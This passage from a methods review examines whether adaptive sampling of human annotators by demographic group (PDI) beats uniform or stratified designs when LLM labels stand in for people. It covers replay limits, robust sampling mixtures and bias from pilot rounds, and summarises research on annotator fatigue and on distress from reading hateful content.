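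All three gains are smaller than their standard errors. The error for older people fell by 2.4 points on politeness (standard error 3.0) and by 0.4 points on offensiveness (standard error 1.3). The error for Black annotators on sarcasm fell by 0.5 points (standard error 2.0). Expressed as percentages, the three reductions average about 10%, plus or minus 14%. They are all in the expected direction, but chance could easily have produced them.

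The evidence for some of the losses is better. The error for people aged 18–34 rose by 2.6 points on politeness (about 2.4 standard errors) and by 4.9 on offensiveness (about 3.8). For people aged 35–49, the increase was about 2.4 standard errors on politeness and 1.8 on offensiveness. On sarcasm, no group's change is clearly different from zero. Of the three increases in average error, only the one on offensiveness is too large to dismiss as chance.

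Coverage is even less certain. The rise from 85% to 95% for older people on politeness means that 19 of 20 intervals contained the pool mean instead of 17. A method with true coverage of 95% would miss three or more times in about 8% of such sets of 20. The 75% coverage for annotators of mixed ethnicity on sarcasm is stronger evidence of a problem, because it means five misses, and a method with 95% coverage would miss that often in only about 0.3% of sets. Uniform PPI therefore probably produces intervals that are too narrow when a group supplies nine labels.

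Running more trials would take only computing time, with no new labels from people or models. About 240 trials per method would detect a fall from 13.6 to 11.2 points four times out of five. Detecting the gain on offensiveness would take over 1,600. Starting both methods from the same burn-in in each trial would make the comparison more precise, so fewer trials would be needed. However, more trials cannot correct for an unusual pool of ratings, and the POPQUORN pools look unusual.

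### Whose ratings were in the pools

Older people gave few of the ratings in the POPQUORN replay pools, although the full dataset has many older annotators. People aged 50 or older gave about 5% of the politeness ratings and about 11% of the offensiveness ratings in the pools. When *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* drew three ratings at random for each text, their shares were 44% and 37%. Women gave about 72% of the offensiveness ratings in the pool, although *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* counts 124 men among the 262 offensiveness annotators.

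Random selection of 1,000 ratings would not produce such differences. Mehrotra and colleagues' test of whether offensiveness ratings vary with age also suggests that the selection was not random. They report 28 degrees of freedom, a number that depends on how many categories the test compares. With five possible ratings, 28 corresponds to eight age brackets, but POPQUORN has ten. Two brackets therefore seem to be missing, although even the smallest would supply more than 50 of 1,000 randomly selected ratings.

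The most plausible explanation is that the pools contain many ratings from few people. Pei and Jurgens gave each annotator 50 texts, so if a pool includes each annotator's full set, its 1,000 ratings come from about 20 people. The roughly 46 politeness ratings from people aged 50 or older could then all come from one person, and so could the roughly 45 offensiveness ratings from Black annotators. This is an inference from the totals, and the pools may have been drawn another way. If it is right, the politeness result for the oldest group shows how well each method recovered one person's average rating and is very weak evidence about older people in general.

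Even if every rating came from a different person, the pool mean would be a poor estimate of the group mean in the population, because an average of 46 yes-or-no ratings has a standard error of about seven points. A 95% coverage rate in the replay means that the intervals usually contained the average of those 46 ratings. They could contain the average for older Americans in general considerably less often.

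The choice of pool also affects how much targeting could gain. A uniform sample of 200 from all the politeness ratings would include about 87 from people aged 50 or older, instead of nine. The estimate for the oldest group would then be roughly as precise as the others, and the case for buying extra labels from them would be much weaker. Real studies can have small groups, and the replay is a fair imitation of one that had trouble recruiting older people, but it is not evidence that older annotators are scarce on the platforms where researchers recruit.

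### What a replay leaves out

Researchers in active learning, where a program chooses which items people should label to train a model, have used replays for years. In *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, Margatina and Aletras (2023) point out that a replay treats every label as equally quick to obtain, although items that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. They also list several studies in which adaptive selection failed to beat random selection, so the mixed results for PDI are not unusual.

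Another concern is that labels treated as unknown in a replay can still influence its design. This happened in the tests of PDI. For POPQUORN, Mehrotra and colleagues used the prompt with the highest coverage for each model, and for sarcasm they used the most accurate one. Either choice required all the human ratings, including the 800 or so that the budget did not cover. Both methods benefited, so the comparison between them may still be fair, but their errors are probably lower than a researcher with 200 labels would achieve.

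Margatina and Aletras, however, argue that replays may give a lower bound on how well adaptive methods work with real data. This may be partly true for PDI, because a replay can use only existing ratings, while a real study could recruit more older people and show them any text. Van der Meer and colleagues faced the same limit when they replayed datasets to test ways of choosing annotators. In two of their three datasets, most annotators had not rated most texts, and they think this contributed to their method's weaker results on those two.

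Recruiting people between rounds could cause problems in a real study. Each adaptive batch in the replays had about 33 labels, fewer than one POPQUORN annotator supplied in one session. A researcher would have to hire several people for very short sessions or rely on the ratings of one or two. In a replay, everyone also answers every request immediately, with their original rating. People who see many offensive comments in a row may become less sensitive to them or stop rating, and a replay cannot include either effect.

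### The missing comparisons

Uniform PPI is a demanding baseline for overall accuracy but an easy one for small groups, because it does not target them. A researcher concerned about a small group would more likely set a quota. Mehrotra and colleagues did not test equal quotas, in which every group supplies the same number of labels, so it is unclear whether the error predictor improves on this much simpler design.

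The reported errors allow a rough estimate for offensiveness. If each age group gave 67 labels, and errors scaled with the number of labels as √(1/n − 1/N), the results would be about as follows.

| Age group | Uniform PPI (reported) | PDI (reported) | Equal quotas (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 2.38 | 7.31 | 2.8 |
| 35–49 | 3.57 | 5.57 | 4.3 |
| 50+ | 5.64 | 5.24 | 2.2 |
| Average | 3.86 | 6.04 | 3.1 |

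Equal quotas would reduce the oldest group's error much more than PDI did, and the younger groups would lose less. They would also require 67 labels from older annotators instead of 26. The oldest group's error would be low partly because of the replay, since 67 labels are more than half of the roughly 108 ratings that define the truth. The comparison would be meaningless on politeness, because the quota would use every rating from older people and make the error zero by definition.

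A quota by age also requires the researcher to choose age in advance. It would not narrow a gap by education or race, while PDI's error predictor uses several traits at once. This flexibility is the main argument for adaptive sampling, but the replays do not show that it helps, because the published POPQUORN errors cover only the trait the researchers chose to focus on.

The replays also lack a comparison with human labels alone. Mehrotra and colleagues give base rates of 44% for politeness and 32% for offensiveness. If these are the shares of ratings that count as yes, and if they are similar in every age group, a plain average of the uniformly sampled human labels would have a typical error of about 6.3 points on politeness and 4.7 on offensiveness, averaged over the three age groups. Uniform PPI had errors of 6.35 and 3.86, so the model labels would not have reduced the error on politeness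 but would have cut it by about a fifth on offensiveness. PDI had errors of 7.10 and 6.04, so on average it would have done worse than the plain average of human labels.

Comparing PDI with a fixed design would help to explain the losses. The fixed design would draw as many labels from each age group as PDI did, but give everyone within a group the same chance of selection. On politeness, the formula predicts that this design would reduce the error for people aged 50 or older to about 11.3 points, the same gain as PDI's, and raise the errors for the two younger groups by only about 1%. If a replay confirmed this, the extra labels would be worth buying, and the losses would be due to how PDI chooses and weights annotators within each group.

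## Simulations and matched comparisons: when adaptive sampling beats simpler designs

In a simulation, researchers set each group's error rate, so they can measure how far apart the rates must be before PDI helps. Mehrotra and colleagues generated 10,000 items with yes-or-no labels, 9,000 from a large group and 1,000 from a small one. They produced the model labels by flipping each true label with a probability that depended only on the group. Four experiments varied the labelling budget, the burn-in, and the small group's extra error and size.

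PDI estimated the small group's mean more precisely than uniform PPI, which was slightly more precise for the large group. Coverage stayed valid for both methods. The differences were clearest when the small group made up less than 10% of the items and when its error rate was more than 20 points above the large group's.

PDI's rule, as printed, would produce this pattern. The table below applies it to four cases, assuming that the model mislabels 10% of the large group's items, that half the budget goes to the burn-in, and that the error predictor estimates both error rates exactly.

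| Small group's share of items | Model error in small group | Small group's labels, compared with uniform sampling | Small group's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | +19% | −8% |
| 10% | 30% | +68% | −23% |
| 5% | 30% | +78% | −25% |
| 30% | 30% | +39% | −15% |

Conditions in the sarcasm replay were less favourable because Black evaluators gave 12% of the ratings and the gap in error was only about ten points.

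The paper is inconsistent about how the budget affects the advantage of adaptive sampling. According to the main text, adaptive sampling has an advantage once the budget reaches 20% of the items, because the researcher needs enough labels to learn whom to ask. According to the appendix, the gain in precision is largest when the budget is small. Both statements describe the same experiment, and neither comes with numbers that would show which is right. The appendix's claim is plausible if the error predictor is already accurate, because error is larger with a small budget and the same percentage reduction then removes more points. But with few labels, the predictor may not be accurate.

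If the main text is right, the replays had too few labels. They used 200, compared with 2,000 in the simulation, though both were 20% of the pool. How much a predictor can learn depends on the number of labels and hardly at all on their share of the pool.

The size of the burn-in mattered less. According to the main text, it had little effect as long as it stayed under half of the budget, and the appendix reports diminishing returns beyond 100 labels. The replays used a burn-in of 100 labels, exactly half of their budget.

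The simulation is also an easy test because the model's error depends only on the group. With real annotators, the predictor has to find the relevant trait among several, and it may fit a pattern that exists only in the burn-in.

### Guarding against bad error predictions

A bad error predictor can make adaptive sampling worse than uniform sampling, because pairs with large errors but tiny selection probabilities can dominate the variance. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) guards against this by mixing adaptive and uniform probabilities in proportions chosen from the data.

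Their preferred mixture is geometric:

π_ρ ∝ π^(1−ρ) · u^ρ

Here π is the adaptive chance, u is the uniform chance, and ρ runs from 0 (fully adaptive) to 1 (fully uniform). The researcher rescales the result to keep the expected number of labels the same.

In this invented example, two kinds of pair, A and B, are equally common, and the budget allows an average sampling chance of 0.2. The error predictor predicts errors nine times as large for A as for B, which gives A a chance of 0.36 and B a chance of 0.04. The last two columns show the part of the variance that depends on sampling, averaged over the pairs. In one column, the predictions are right, and the errors are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. In the other, both kinds of pair have the same squared error, 0.41.

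| Sampling rule | Chance for A | Chance for B | Variance if the predictor is right | Variance if A and B have equal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (ρ = 1) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Adaptive (ρ = 0) | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 5.28 |
| Halfway (ρ = 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 2.32 |

A correct predictor halves the variance, but a wrong one more than triples it. The halfway mixture keeps about four-fifths of the possible gain and avoids about four-fifths of the possible loss.

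Li and colleagues choose ρ by assuming that the predicted errors may be wrong by up to a certain amount, then taking the value with the lowest variance in the worst case within that limit. They set the limit by cross-validation, which repeatedly tests the predictions on data held back from fitting. When the predictions are poor, the limit is wide and the mixture moves towards uniform sampling. They allow for error because, if the adaptive chances are already proportional to the predicted errors, minimising the variance calculated from those predictions always gives ρ = 0, however bad the predictions are.

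They tested this on the Pew survey that Zrnic and Candès had used, estimating the share of people who approved of Joe Biden's political messaging. With a short burn-in, standard active sampling had a much higher variance than uniform sampling, and it became the better method only as the burn-in grew. The robust mixture was never worse than either method, and its ρ fell as the error predictions improved. A test on 2019 California census data, which estimated how income varies with age after controlling for sex, gave similar results, with the robust mixture beating both alternatives.

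In three text-labelling tasks, GPT-4o's stated confidence directly determined each text's chance of selection. The model was often overconfident, which gave some texts a very small chance, and standard active sampling often produced wide intervals. The robust mixture was essentially never worse than the other two methods.

The guarantee behind these results applies to large samples and requires an accurate estimate of the best ρ. Li and colleagues also warn that their procedure is sensitive to how much error it allows for in the predictions. A badly chosen limit can put the mixture too close to uniform sampling or too far from it.

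PDI has a simpler safeguard, a fixed 10% uniform share. A share chosen from the data could be much larger when a burn-in gives little reason to prefer one group. This would help with traits such as gender in the sarcasm data, where there was no gap in error. But Li and colleagues choose ρ to make a single estimate precise, and they did not test a version designed to give good estimates for small groups. That version would need a different criterion, for example the sum of the group variances.

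### How much the choice of labels contributes

Targeting may add little even on the Pew survey. Zrnic and Candès's sequential method gives equal weight to uniform sampling and sampling based on the model's uncertainty. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) reran the published code, changing only this mixture. Purely uniform sampling gave slightly narrower intervals than the equal mixture. On two other real datasets and one synthetic one, its intervals were about as narrow, and often narrower.

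The differences were small, and the Pew result is an average of only ten runs. If that result holds up, targeting contributed less to the saving that Zrnic and Candès reported on this survey than their comparison suggested. Sfyraki and Wang also offer a theoretical argument, but it is less relevant to targeting because it covers rules that set the chance of a human label without looking at the current item. They show that such a rule converges to the highest chance the budget allows. This makes sense because a rule that cannot target items has no reason to hold back any of the budget.

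Baumann and colleagues compared sampling methods on a much larger set of tasks. They chose texts for human labelling at random, by where the model stated the lowest confidence, or with the error predictor from confidence-driven inference. They then used the human labels alone, inserted them among the model labels without further correction, or applied a statistical correction. The budgets ranged from 25 to 1,000 human labels.

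The choice of texts mattered much less than how the labels were used. Inserting human labels among uncorrected model labels still produced false effects in 30–38% of cases where no effect existed. Confidence-driven inference reduced this to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, but it missed real effects more often, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 labels, using the human labels alone led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time, less often on average than any method that also used model labels.

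This is a reason not to expect much from clever sampling, but it is only indirect evidence about PDI. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so their tests contain almost none of the variation that PDI is meant to measure. They also selected texts rather than people. Their best models date from 2025 or earlier, and more accurate model labels would make correction more attractive relative to using human labels alone.

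### Nineteen question-answering systems

A comparison with uniform sampling can make an adaptive method look better than it is, because some simple designs beat uniform sampling. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested adaptive methods against one such design. They used 19 systems from the AttributedQA dataset, which had all answered the same 1,000 questions and cited evidence for their answers. Each answer has an automatic score and a human label. The human label records whether the evidence supports the answer, according to a majority of five raters.

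The researchers hid the human labels, let each method reveal about 250 per system, and compared each method's estimate with the true share of supported answers. They judged the methods by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth over many repetitions.

Their simple design sorts a system's answers by automatic score into ten bins of 100, has people label 25 random answers from each bin, and averages the labels to get a stratified human mean. It uses the scores only to spread the labels evenly across answers that look good, doubtful or bad, and it needs no pilot round or error predictor.

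One adaptive method was a modified version of Li and colleagues' robust sampling. It used a pilot of 32 labels to estimate where the automatic scores were likely to be wrong. Its matched control used the same pilot and formula, but gave all remaining answers an equal chance of selection. The researchers also tested a version of Zrnic and Candès's active inference that never exceeds the labelling budget. A ratio below 1 in the table favours the adaptive method.

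| Adaptive method | Compared with | Systems where the adaptive method had the lower error | Median ratio of mean squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust active sampling | Its uniform control | 18 of 19 | 0.87 |
| Robust active sampling | Stratified human mean | 4 of 19 | 1.05 |
| Capped active inference | Stratified human mean | 7 of 19 | 1.07 |

Targeting therefore improved the robust method, but for most systems that method was still less accurate than a plain average over ten bins. Robust sampling also controls only the expected number of labels, and the actual number exceeded 250 in about 48% of runs. Adjusting for the actual number did not change the counts in the table, but a researcher who cannot pay for extra labels would need a different rule.

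The bins work so well because they already use most of the information in the scores. For one system, random sampling without bins gave a mean squared error almost three times as large. With bins, even the best possible linear correction based on the scores reduced the error by only 1.5–5.3%. Shuffling the scores among the answers removed the benefit of the bins.

Dividing the labels unequally among the bins was riskier. Liu and colleagues assigned more labels to bins where the scores implied more uncertainty, without a pilot. Mean squared error fell by up to 50% for 13 systems but rose by 72% for another. In that system's top bin, scores close to 1 implied that nearly every answer had good support, so the rule cut the bin's quota from 25 labels to 5, but 23% of the answers lacked support. The equivalent mistake in PDI would be to give a group too few labels because the predictor overestimates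 how well the model represents it.

### Learning quotas from a pilot

A pilot could reveal such a mistake. Liu and colleagues used 50 of the 250 labels for a pilot, with five in each bin, and used the results to divide the other 200. They then had to combine the pilot labels with the later ones. The obvious method, averaging all the labels in each bin, can introduce bias.

This is the same bias that affects an adaptive survey of drug use. Suppose the model labels as inoffensive 30% of comments that a group's members find offensive, and that they agree with its labels on the rest. The correct adjustment to the model's average is then +30 points. A researcher collects five pilot ratings from the group. If none reveals an error, which happens 17% of the time, the researcher buys only one more rating. Otherwise the researcher buys 15 more.

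In the unlucky cases, the pooled adjustment averages 5 points, because one later rating cannot outweigh five misleading ones. In the other cases it averages 31.5. The overall average is 27.1, almost three points too low, even though every rating came from a random draw. The numbers are invented, but the estimate generally stays too close to the model label when the model errs mostly in one direction.

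Across the 19 systems tested, pooling introduced a bias of up to 1.83 percentage points. It still had a lower mean squared error than the single-round stratified mean for 14 systems, because the drop in variance outweighed the bias. Liu and colleagues also tried two unbiased ways of combining the labels. The first uses the pilot labels only for the answers they belong to and estimates the rest of each bin from the later labels. It did not improve on the single-round design for any system. The second combines the two rounds with weights fixed before the pilot, and it improved on the single-round design for one system.

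With pooling, quotas calculated from the scores alone gave a lower error than those learned from the pilot for all 19 systems. Averaging the two sets of quotas worked best. The average beat the score-based quotas for 17 systems and lowered the mean squared error by a median of 7%. In eight comparisons on datasets of human preferences between answers, however, it beat the score-based quotas only once. Learning from a pilot can evidently improve the quotas, but five labels per bin are too few to rely on fully.

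Confidence intervals degraded more than the estimates did. With learned quotas and pooling, 95% intervals contained the true value only 75–91% of the time, depending on the system. Even for the unbiased estimate with fixed weights, they contained it only 85–93% of the time.

Liu and colleagues traced this to two causes. First, the intervals were often too narrow. The estimated variance was right on average only because a few very large values offset many small ones, and its median was 55–75% of the true variance. Substituting a nearly exact variance raised coverage to about 94–95% for the estimate with fixed weights, but only to 87–95% for pooling. The second cause was bias in the pooled estimate, and subtracting it as well brought pooling's coverage up to 95%. The averaged quotas, which had given the best estimates, still had coverage of only 88–94%.

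### Applying the results to annotator groups

Liu and colleagues did not study groups of annotators. Every system had its own budget, so the methods never had to shift labels from one group to another, and the majority vote of five raters removed most of the disagreement. Their counts of 18 and 4 therefore don't predict how often PDI would win or lose. But PDI's published tests compare it with uniform PPI, which corresponds to the easier comparison.

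The bias from reusing a pilot could apply directly to PDI, because it keeps its burn-in labels. If PDI weights each label by the pair's overall chance of selection, then burn-in and later ratings from annotators with the same profile count equally, as they do in pooling. Estimates would then tend to lean towards the model labels, which the method is meant to prevent. Weighting each label by its chance in the round that selected it would largely remove this bias, but it would give some labels very large weights. A third option is to combine separate estimates from the burn-in and the later rounds, using weights fixed in advance, though this would lose some precision.

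PDI's coverage in the replays was much better than the coverage for learned quotas in Liu and colleagues' study, although the PDI estimate is uncertain with twenty trials per group. The bootstrap may handle small samples better than the normal intervals Liu and colleagues used.

Nobody has yet compared PDI with a simple alternative based on the stratified human mean. A researcher could fix the number of ratings from each group in advance and spread them over texts with low, middling and high model labels. With 30 ratings from people aged 50 or older, each range would get about ten. The researcher would average the human ratings within each range and weight each average by the number of texts in that range. This design uses the model's labels, which PDI's error predictor ignores, and has no burn-in.

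The gain would probably be smaller than for the 19 systems. On the preference datasets, where people's judgements were harder to predict from the scores, leaving out the bins increased the mean squared error by only 7–62%. Small groups also limit the number of bins. In one preference dataset with a budget of 100 labels, using ten bins for each of four task types left 30 of the 40 bins with only two labels, too few to estimate a variance well. Five bins per task type gave more accurate estimates.

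A researcher who wants to compare groups should also consider which texts each group rates. Liu and colleagues found that the score-based quotas, despite improving the estimates for 13 of the 19 systems, identified the best system less often than equal quotas did (97.2% of the time instead of 99.1%). A ranking depends on the errors in the differences between estimates:

Var(θ̂_1 − θ̂_2) = Var(θ̂_1) + Var(θ̂_2) − 2 · Cov(θ̂_1, θ̂_2)

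If two groups rate the same texts, an unusually offensive selection raises both averages, and part of that error cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. Less of the error cancels if an adaptive method sends the groups different texts. An adaptive method can therefore estimate each group's average more precisely but be less reliable for identifying which group takes more offence.

### Choosing annotators to train a classifier

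Researchers can also choose annotators without using demographics. Van der Meer and colleagues do this in annotator-centric active learning, which trains a classifier to predict how people would label new texts. At each step, the method selects texts and then one annotator for each. One strategy picks the person who has most often used the label that is rarest so far. Another picks the person for whom the new text differs most from the texts they have already labelled, and a third picks the person whose labelling history is least like that of the other available annotators.

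The researchers measured the divergence between the classifier's predicted distribution of labels and people's actual labels, where 0 is a perfect match. They calculated it for all annotators together and for the 10% whom the classifier served worst. In the DICES dataset of chatbot conversations, choosing the annotator least like the others, rather than one at random, reduced the divergence for the worst-served 10% from 0.453 to 0.370 but raised the overall divergence from 0.100 to 0.142. An accuracy score for the worst-served annotators barely changed.

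This resembles the trade-off in PDI's replays. On DICES, the three strategies needed 30–38% fewer labels than training on the full dataset, and choosing annotators at random needed 37% fewer. The saving seems to have come mainly from asking one person about each text instead of many, rather than from choosing whom to ask.

On the other datasets, targeting did little for the worst-served annotators. DICES has about 73 ratings for each conversation, so a strategy has many people to choose from, whereas a dataset of tweets about moral values has about four ratings per tweet, from a pool of only 23 annotators. When texts were chosen at random, the divergence for the worst-served annotators in the tweet dataset was 0.247 with randomly chosen annotators and 0.243 to 0.249 with the three strategies. On the hate speech dataset, which has about three ratings per comment, the divergence fell only from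 0.489 to about 0.48. Van der Meer and colleagues conclude that their approach depends on a large and diverse pool of annotators.

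## Studies of annotators: workload, distress and pay

Nobody has measured how adaptive oversampling affects the annotators it selects. The tests of PDI only replayed old ratings, so estimates of the burden on annotators come from studies of people who do related work. These people are annotators, content moderators (who decide whether posts break a platform's rules) or testers who try to make language models produce harmful output.

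Most of this research concerns harmful material, so it is little help in judging mild tasks such as rating emails for politeness. These may be tedious, but there is no obvious reason they would distress anyone.

### How much each annotator reads

The extra labels in the PDI replays would have taken almost no time. In *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 80 people each judged 100 Korean news comments. Those who saw the comments unaltered took 18 minutes on average, or about 11 seconds per comment. At that pace, the four extra offensiveness ratings that PDI drew from people aged 50 or older would have taken the whole group less than a minute.

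A large project could require much more. Suppose a researcher buys 100,000 human labels, and a small group supplies 8,000 of them under adaptive sampling instead of 5,000 under uniform sampling. The extra 3,000 labels take about nine hours in total. The effect on each annotator depends on the load per person, the number of items one annotator labels. If 100 people share the extra work, each spends five or six minutes on it. If only three people share it, each spends three hours on the extra labels and eight hours on the whole task.

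Both situations are realistic. In POPQUORN, hundreds of annotators rated about 50 texts each, while in HS-Brexit three Muslim immigrants supplied every label for their group. The workload per person is also heavy in other projects with few annotators or many ratings per text. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes 350 chatbot conversations of up to five turns, each rated by 123 people. If the same 123 people rated them all, each would have spent almost six hours on the task at a minute per conversation. For *Directed Social Regard* (2026), a study of hostility and support in online media, a staffing agency supplied four part-time annotators. They worked about 20 hours a week for eight weeks on texts that the researchers thought might affect the annotators' mental health.

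Small groups often have too few people to share the work. According to Amin and colleagues, the pool of participants shrinks sharply as researchers add demographic filters, such as non-binary identity or place of residence, and recruitment becomes slower and more expensive. They warn that including even slightly more genders than women and men can make it infeasible to collect some judgements on a large scale. For *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) recruited through the platform Prolific and needed several rounds, with changing filters, to find 30 crowd workers who varied in gender, ethnicity and disability. Ten of the 30 were Black and one was Asian.

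The usual platforms have almost no annotators from some groups. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate speech data in African languages, could not use Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk because annotators for those languages were unavailable there, so it recruited and trained native speakers. For several of the languages, three annotators labelled each tweet.

None of these studies counts how many eligible people a platform has, or how often it invites the same ones again. The published PDI results also omit the number of different people who produced each group's labels. Without that number, nobody can tell whether a 60% increase in a group's labels is a trivial burden or a heavy one. A researcher who uses the method on new data could easily record it.

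### Fatigue on mild tasks

On a mild task, the main risk of giving each annotator a lot of work is probably fatigue. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The researchers looked for "autopilot", in which an annotator keeps choosing the same label without much thought. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch. The trend was clear for two of the three annotators, whose runs of five or more became more common from the fifth batch onward. Agreement between annotators fell most steeply in the same batches.

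Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but the texts could also have changed. If three labels are equally common and come in random order, the average run of the same label is 1.5 texts long. If one label fits 64% of the texts and the other two fit 18% each, the average rises to 1.9, even for a fully alert annotator. The fall in agreement makes fatigue more likely, but three people are too few to show how common the problem is.

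Annotator fatigue could also cause PDI to misdirect labelling. Suppose a group's ratings have an average squared error of 0.5 against the model labels, and fatigue makes a fifth of the ratings random. On a five-point scale, a random rating has an average squared error of 3 against a model label of 2, so the group's average doubles to 1.0. The error predictor would count this increase as model error, and PDI would assign more labelling to the same tired people.

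Rating on autopilot could have the opposite effect. On a set of mostly harmless comments, an annotator who rates everything 1 will agree with the model most of the time, and PDI may then select that annotator's group too rarely. Both effects are inferences from how the method works, and no experiment has tested them.

Speed checks can catch some of this. The DICES researchers calculated how often each rater took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time, because many very fast ratings suggest inattention. In an adaptive study, researchers would have to run this check before each refit of the error predictor, because by the end of the study the bad ratings would already have influenced whom they asked.

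### Distress from hateful text

Researchers have seldom studied how reading hate speech affects annotators. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports finding no earlier analysis of how frequent exposure affects annotators' well-being. Al Emadi and Zaghouani's *Emotional Toll and Coping Strategies* (2024) reviews existing literature on the subject and presents no new data.

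Two surveys of annotators gave very different results. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), people who rated toxic text compared its effect on their well-being with that of similar tasks without negative language. They answered after their first 100 ratings and then roughly every 2 hours and 45 minutes. Going by each person's most negative answer, 30.2% felt "much more" negatively affected, 32.1% felt "a bit more" affected, 26.4% noticed no difference and 11.3% felt less affected. These percentages fit a sample of 53 people, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 75% for the share who felt worse.

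The surveys in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) found much less harm. In one task, 12 of 533 completed surveys (2.3%) indicated a more negative effect than from similar work. In another, 13 of 209 raters (6.2%) reported a more negative effect than from similar tasks without harmful language.

Part of the gap arises because the 2021 figure counts people, while the 2.3% is a share of surveys. Someone who reports a negative effect in one of ten surveys counts as affected in the 2021 figure but adds only one negative survey out of ten to the later one. The later project also let annotators skip tasks and mixed rules about harm with other rules. Its researchers were surprised by the difference and cautioned against comparing the figures directly.

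Both surveys asked people to compare the task with other work from memory. Park and colleagues measured mood directly by asking participants, before and after the task, to rate how strongly they felt six pleasant and six unpleasant emotions. These ratings give a mood balance between −24 and 24. In the task, participants decided whether to delete each of 100 comments, half of them hateful, and rated how hateful each one was. Among the 20 people who saw unaltered comments, the average mood balance fell from 12.00 to 1.95, and the average fatigue score rose from 2.60 to 9.05 on a scale from −28 to 54.

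That is a large change for 18 minutes of work, but the hateful comments may not account for all of it. Participants followed a one-minute meditation video before the first questionnaire, which could have raised their initial mood. No group rated only harmless comments, so some of the fall may be due to boredom. Participants answered the second questionnaire straight after the task, and nobody checked later how long the effect lasted.

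Evidence on longer exposure comes mostly from content moderators. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company, a much higher response rate than an open online survey could achieve. They found moderate to severe psychological distress in 24.4% and low well-being in 28.8%. About a third had scores associated with clinical depression. In an earlier anonymous online survey, the rate of moderate to severe distress was 34.6%.

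Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored 4.5 points higher on a 0 to 40 distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. The two less exposed groups scored almost the same, which suggests that distress rises sharply when exposure becomes daily, rather than steadily as exposure becomes more frequent. But moderators judged for themselves what was distressing, so those who were already unwell may have reported more of it. The survey also had no comparison group in other jobs. Of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support, half thought the move had improved their well-being.

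*Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026), published in November, reports on a dispute with moderators in Nairobi who say the job harmed them. Think Global Health's *Data Workers and the Mental Toll of Cleaning the Internet* calls for better conditions, preparation and support for African moderators. Both are reasons to take the risk seriously, but neither measures how common the harm is.

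People who test models for harmful output face an additional strain, because they have to think up ways of provoking it, document the result and start again. *When Testing AI Tests Us* discusses their mental health largely by analogy with moderators. Annotators in a study like PDI's are less comparable to these testers, since they only read and rate.

How far these findings apply to adaptive sampling depends on how much each person rates. Judging by the Korean experiment, someone who rates 50 Reddit comments once might feel upset for a short time, but surveys of professional moderators are weak evidence that this person would develop clinical distress. Those surveys become much more relevant if the same few people rate abusive text for several hours a day over weeks, as a small pool might require.

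### Text that attacks the annotator's own group

Oversampling would be more harmful if members of a group suffer more from reading attacks on that group. The evidence that they do is suggestive. Park and colleagues cite research in which hate speech also affected onlookers who shared the target's identity. In their interviews, one participant expected hate against their own gender to hurt more than a comment whose target was hidden, but this is a single person's expectation rather than a comparison between groups.

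More data exist on how people label such texts. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) compared labels from members of the group under attack with other people's labels for the same posts. Members had a mild tendency to see more hate, though this was not true of every group. A higher rating might reflect greater distress or, equally, better knowledge of what a phrase means, so these labels cannot show whether members find the work more distressing.

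Some researchers ask annotators to think about their own identity while they work. Arzberger and colleagues asked 30 participants to judge how fair short texts were and explain which parts of their background had shaped the judgement. The task took 32 minutes on average. Participants gave richer reasons and sometimes changed their view, but the researchers also found a tension between this reflection and its emotional demands.

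In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), participants read plausibly hateful social media content and described their own relevant experiences. Several disclosed discrimination, insecure immigration status or religious hostility. The researchers limited the length of the exchange, ended it with a turn for winding down, and did not press people who gave short answers on sensitive subjects. They regard the emotional labour as a burden on the workers.

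PDI requires much less of annotators, who state their age, gender and education and then rate texts. Its error predictor also does not use the text, so a person's extra items are no more likely than the others to concern their own group. That could change if researchers add text features to the predictor, as Mehrotra and colleagues suggest. A model may predict a group's ratings least accurately on texts about that group, and a better error predictor would then give that group's members more of those texts. The improvement in precision could come with more distress per label.

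In a dataset such as HS-Brexit, even uniform sampling exposes a few Muslim immigrants to attacks on people like themselves.

### Protections that researchers have tested

Park and colleagues tested whether changes to the text protect its readers. For one group of participants, they hid the person or group under attack behind a grey bar. For another, they used a language model to replace offensive expressions with milder ones. A further group got both changes but could click to see the original words. Each group had 20 people.

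| What participants saw | Mood balance, before → after | Fatigue, before → after | Average time (minutes) | Average rating of hateful comments (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered comments | 12.00 → 1.95 | 2.60 → 9.05 | 18.1 | 3.94 |
| Target hidden | 10.65 → 2.70 | 2.25 → 6.20 | 18.1 | 3.56 |
| Offensive words softened | 10.35 → 0.20 | 2.80 → 8.35 | 26.1 | 3.66 |
| Both, with originals available | 10.35 → −0.30 | 3.75 → 10.50 | 25.2 | 3.58 |

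Mood fell and fatigue rose in every group, and afterwards the groups did not differ significantly. With 20 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences between two groups of at least about 0.9 standard deviations, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. People who saw softened comments also spent about eight minutes longer on the task, which may have cancelled some of the relief. Still, 75% of those who saw only the softened wording agreed that it had protected their well-being, so users' approval appears to be weak evidence that a protection works.

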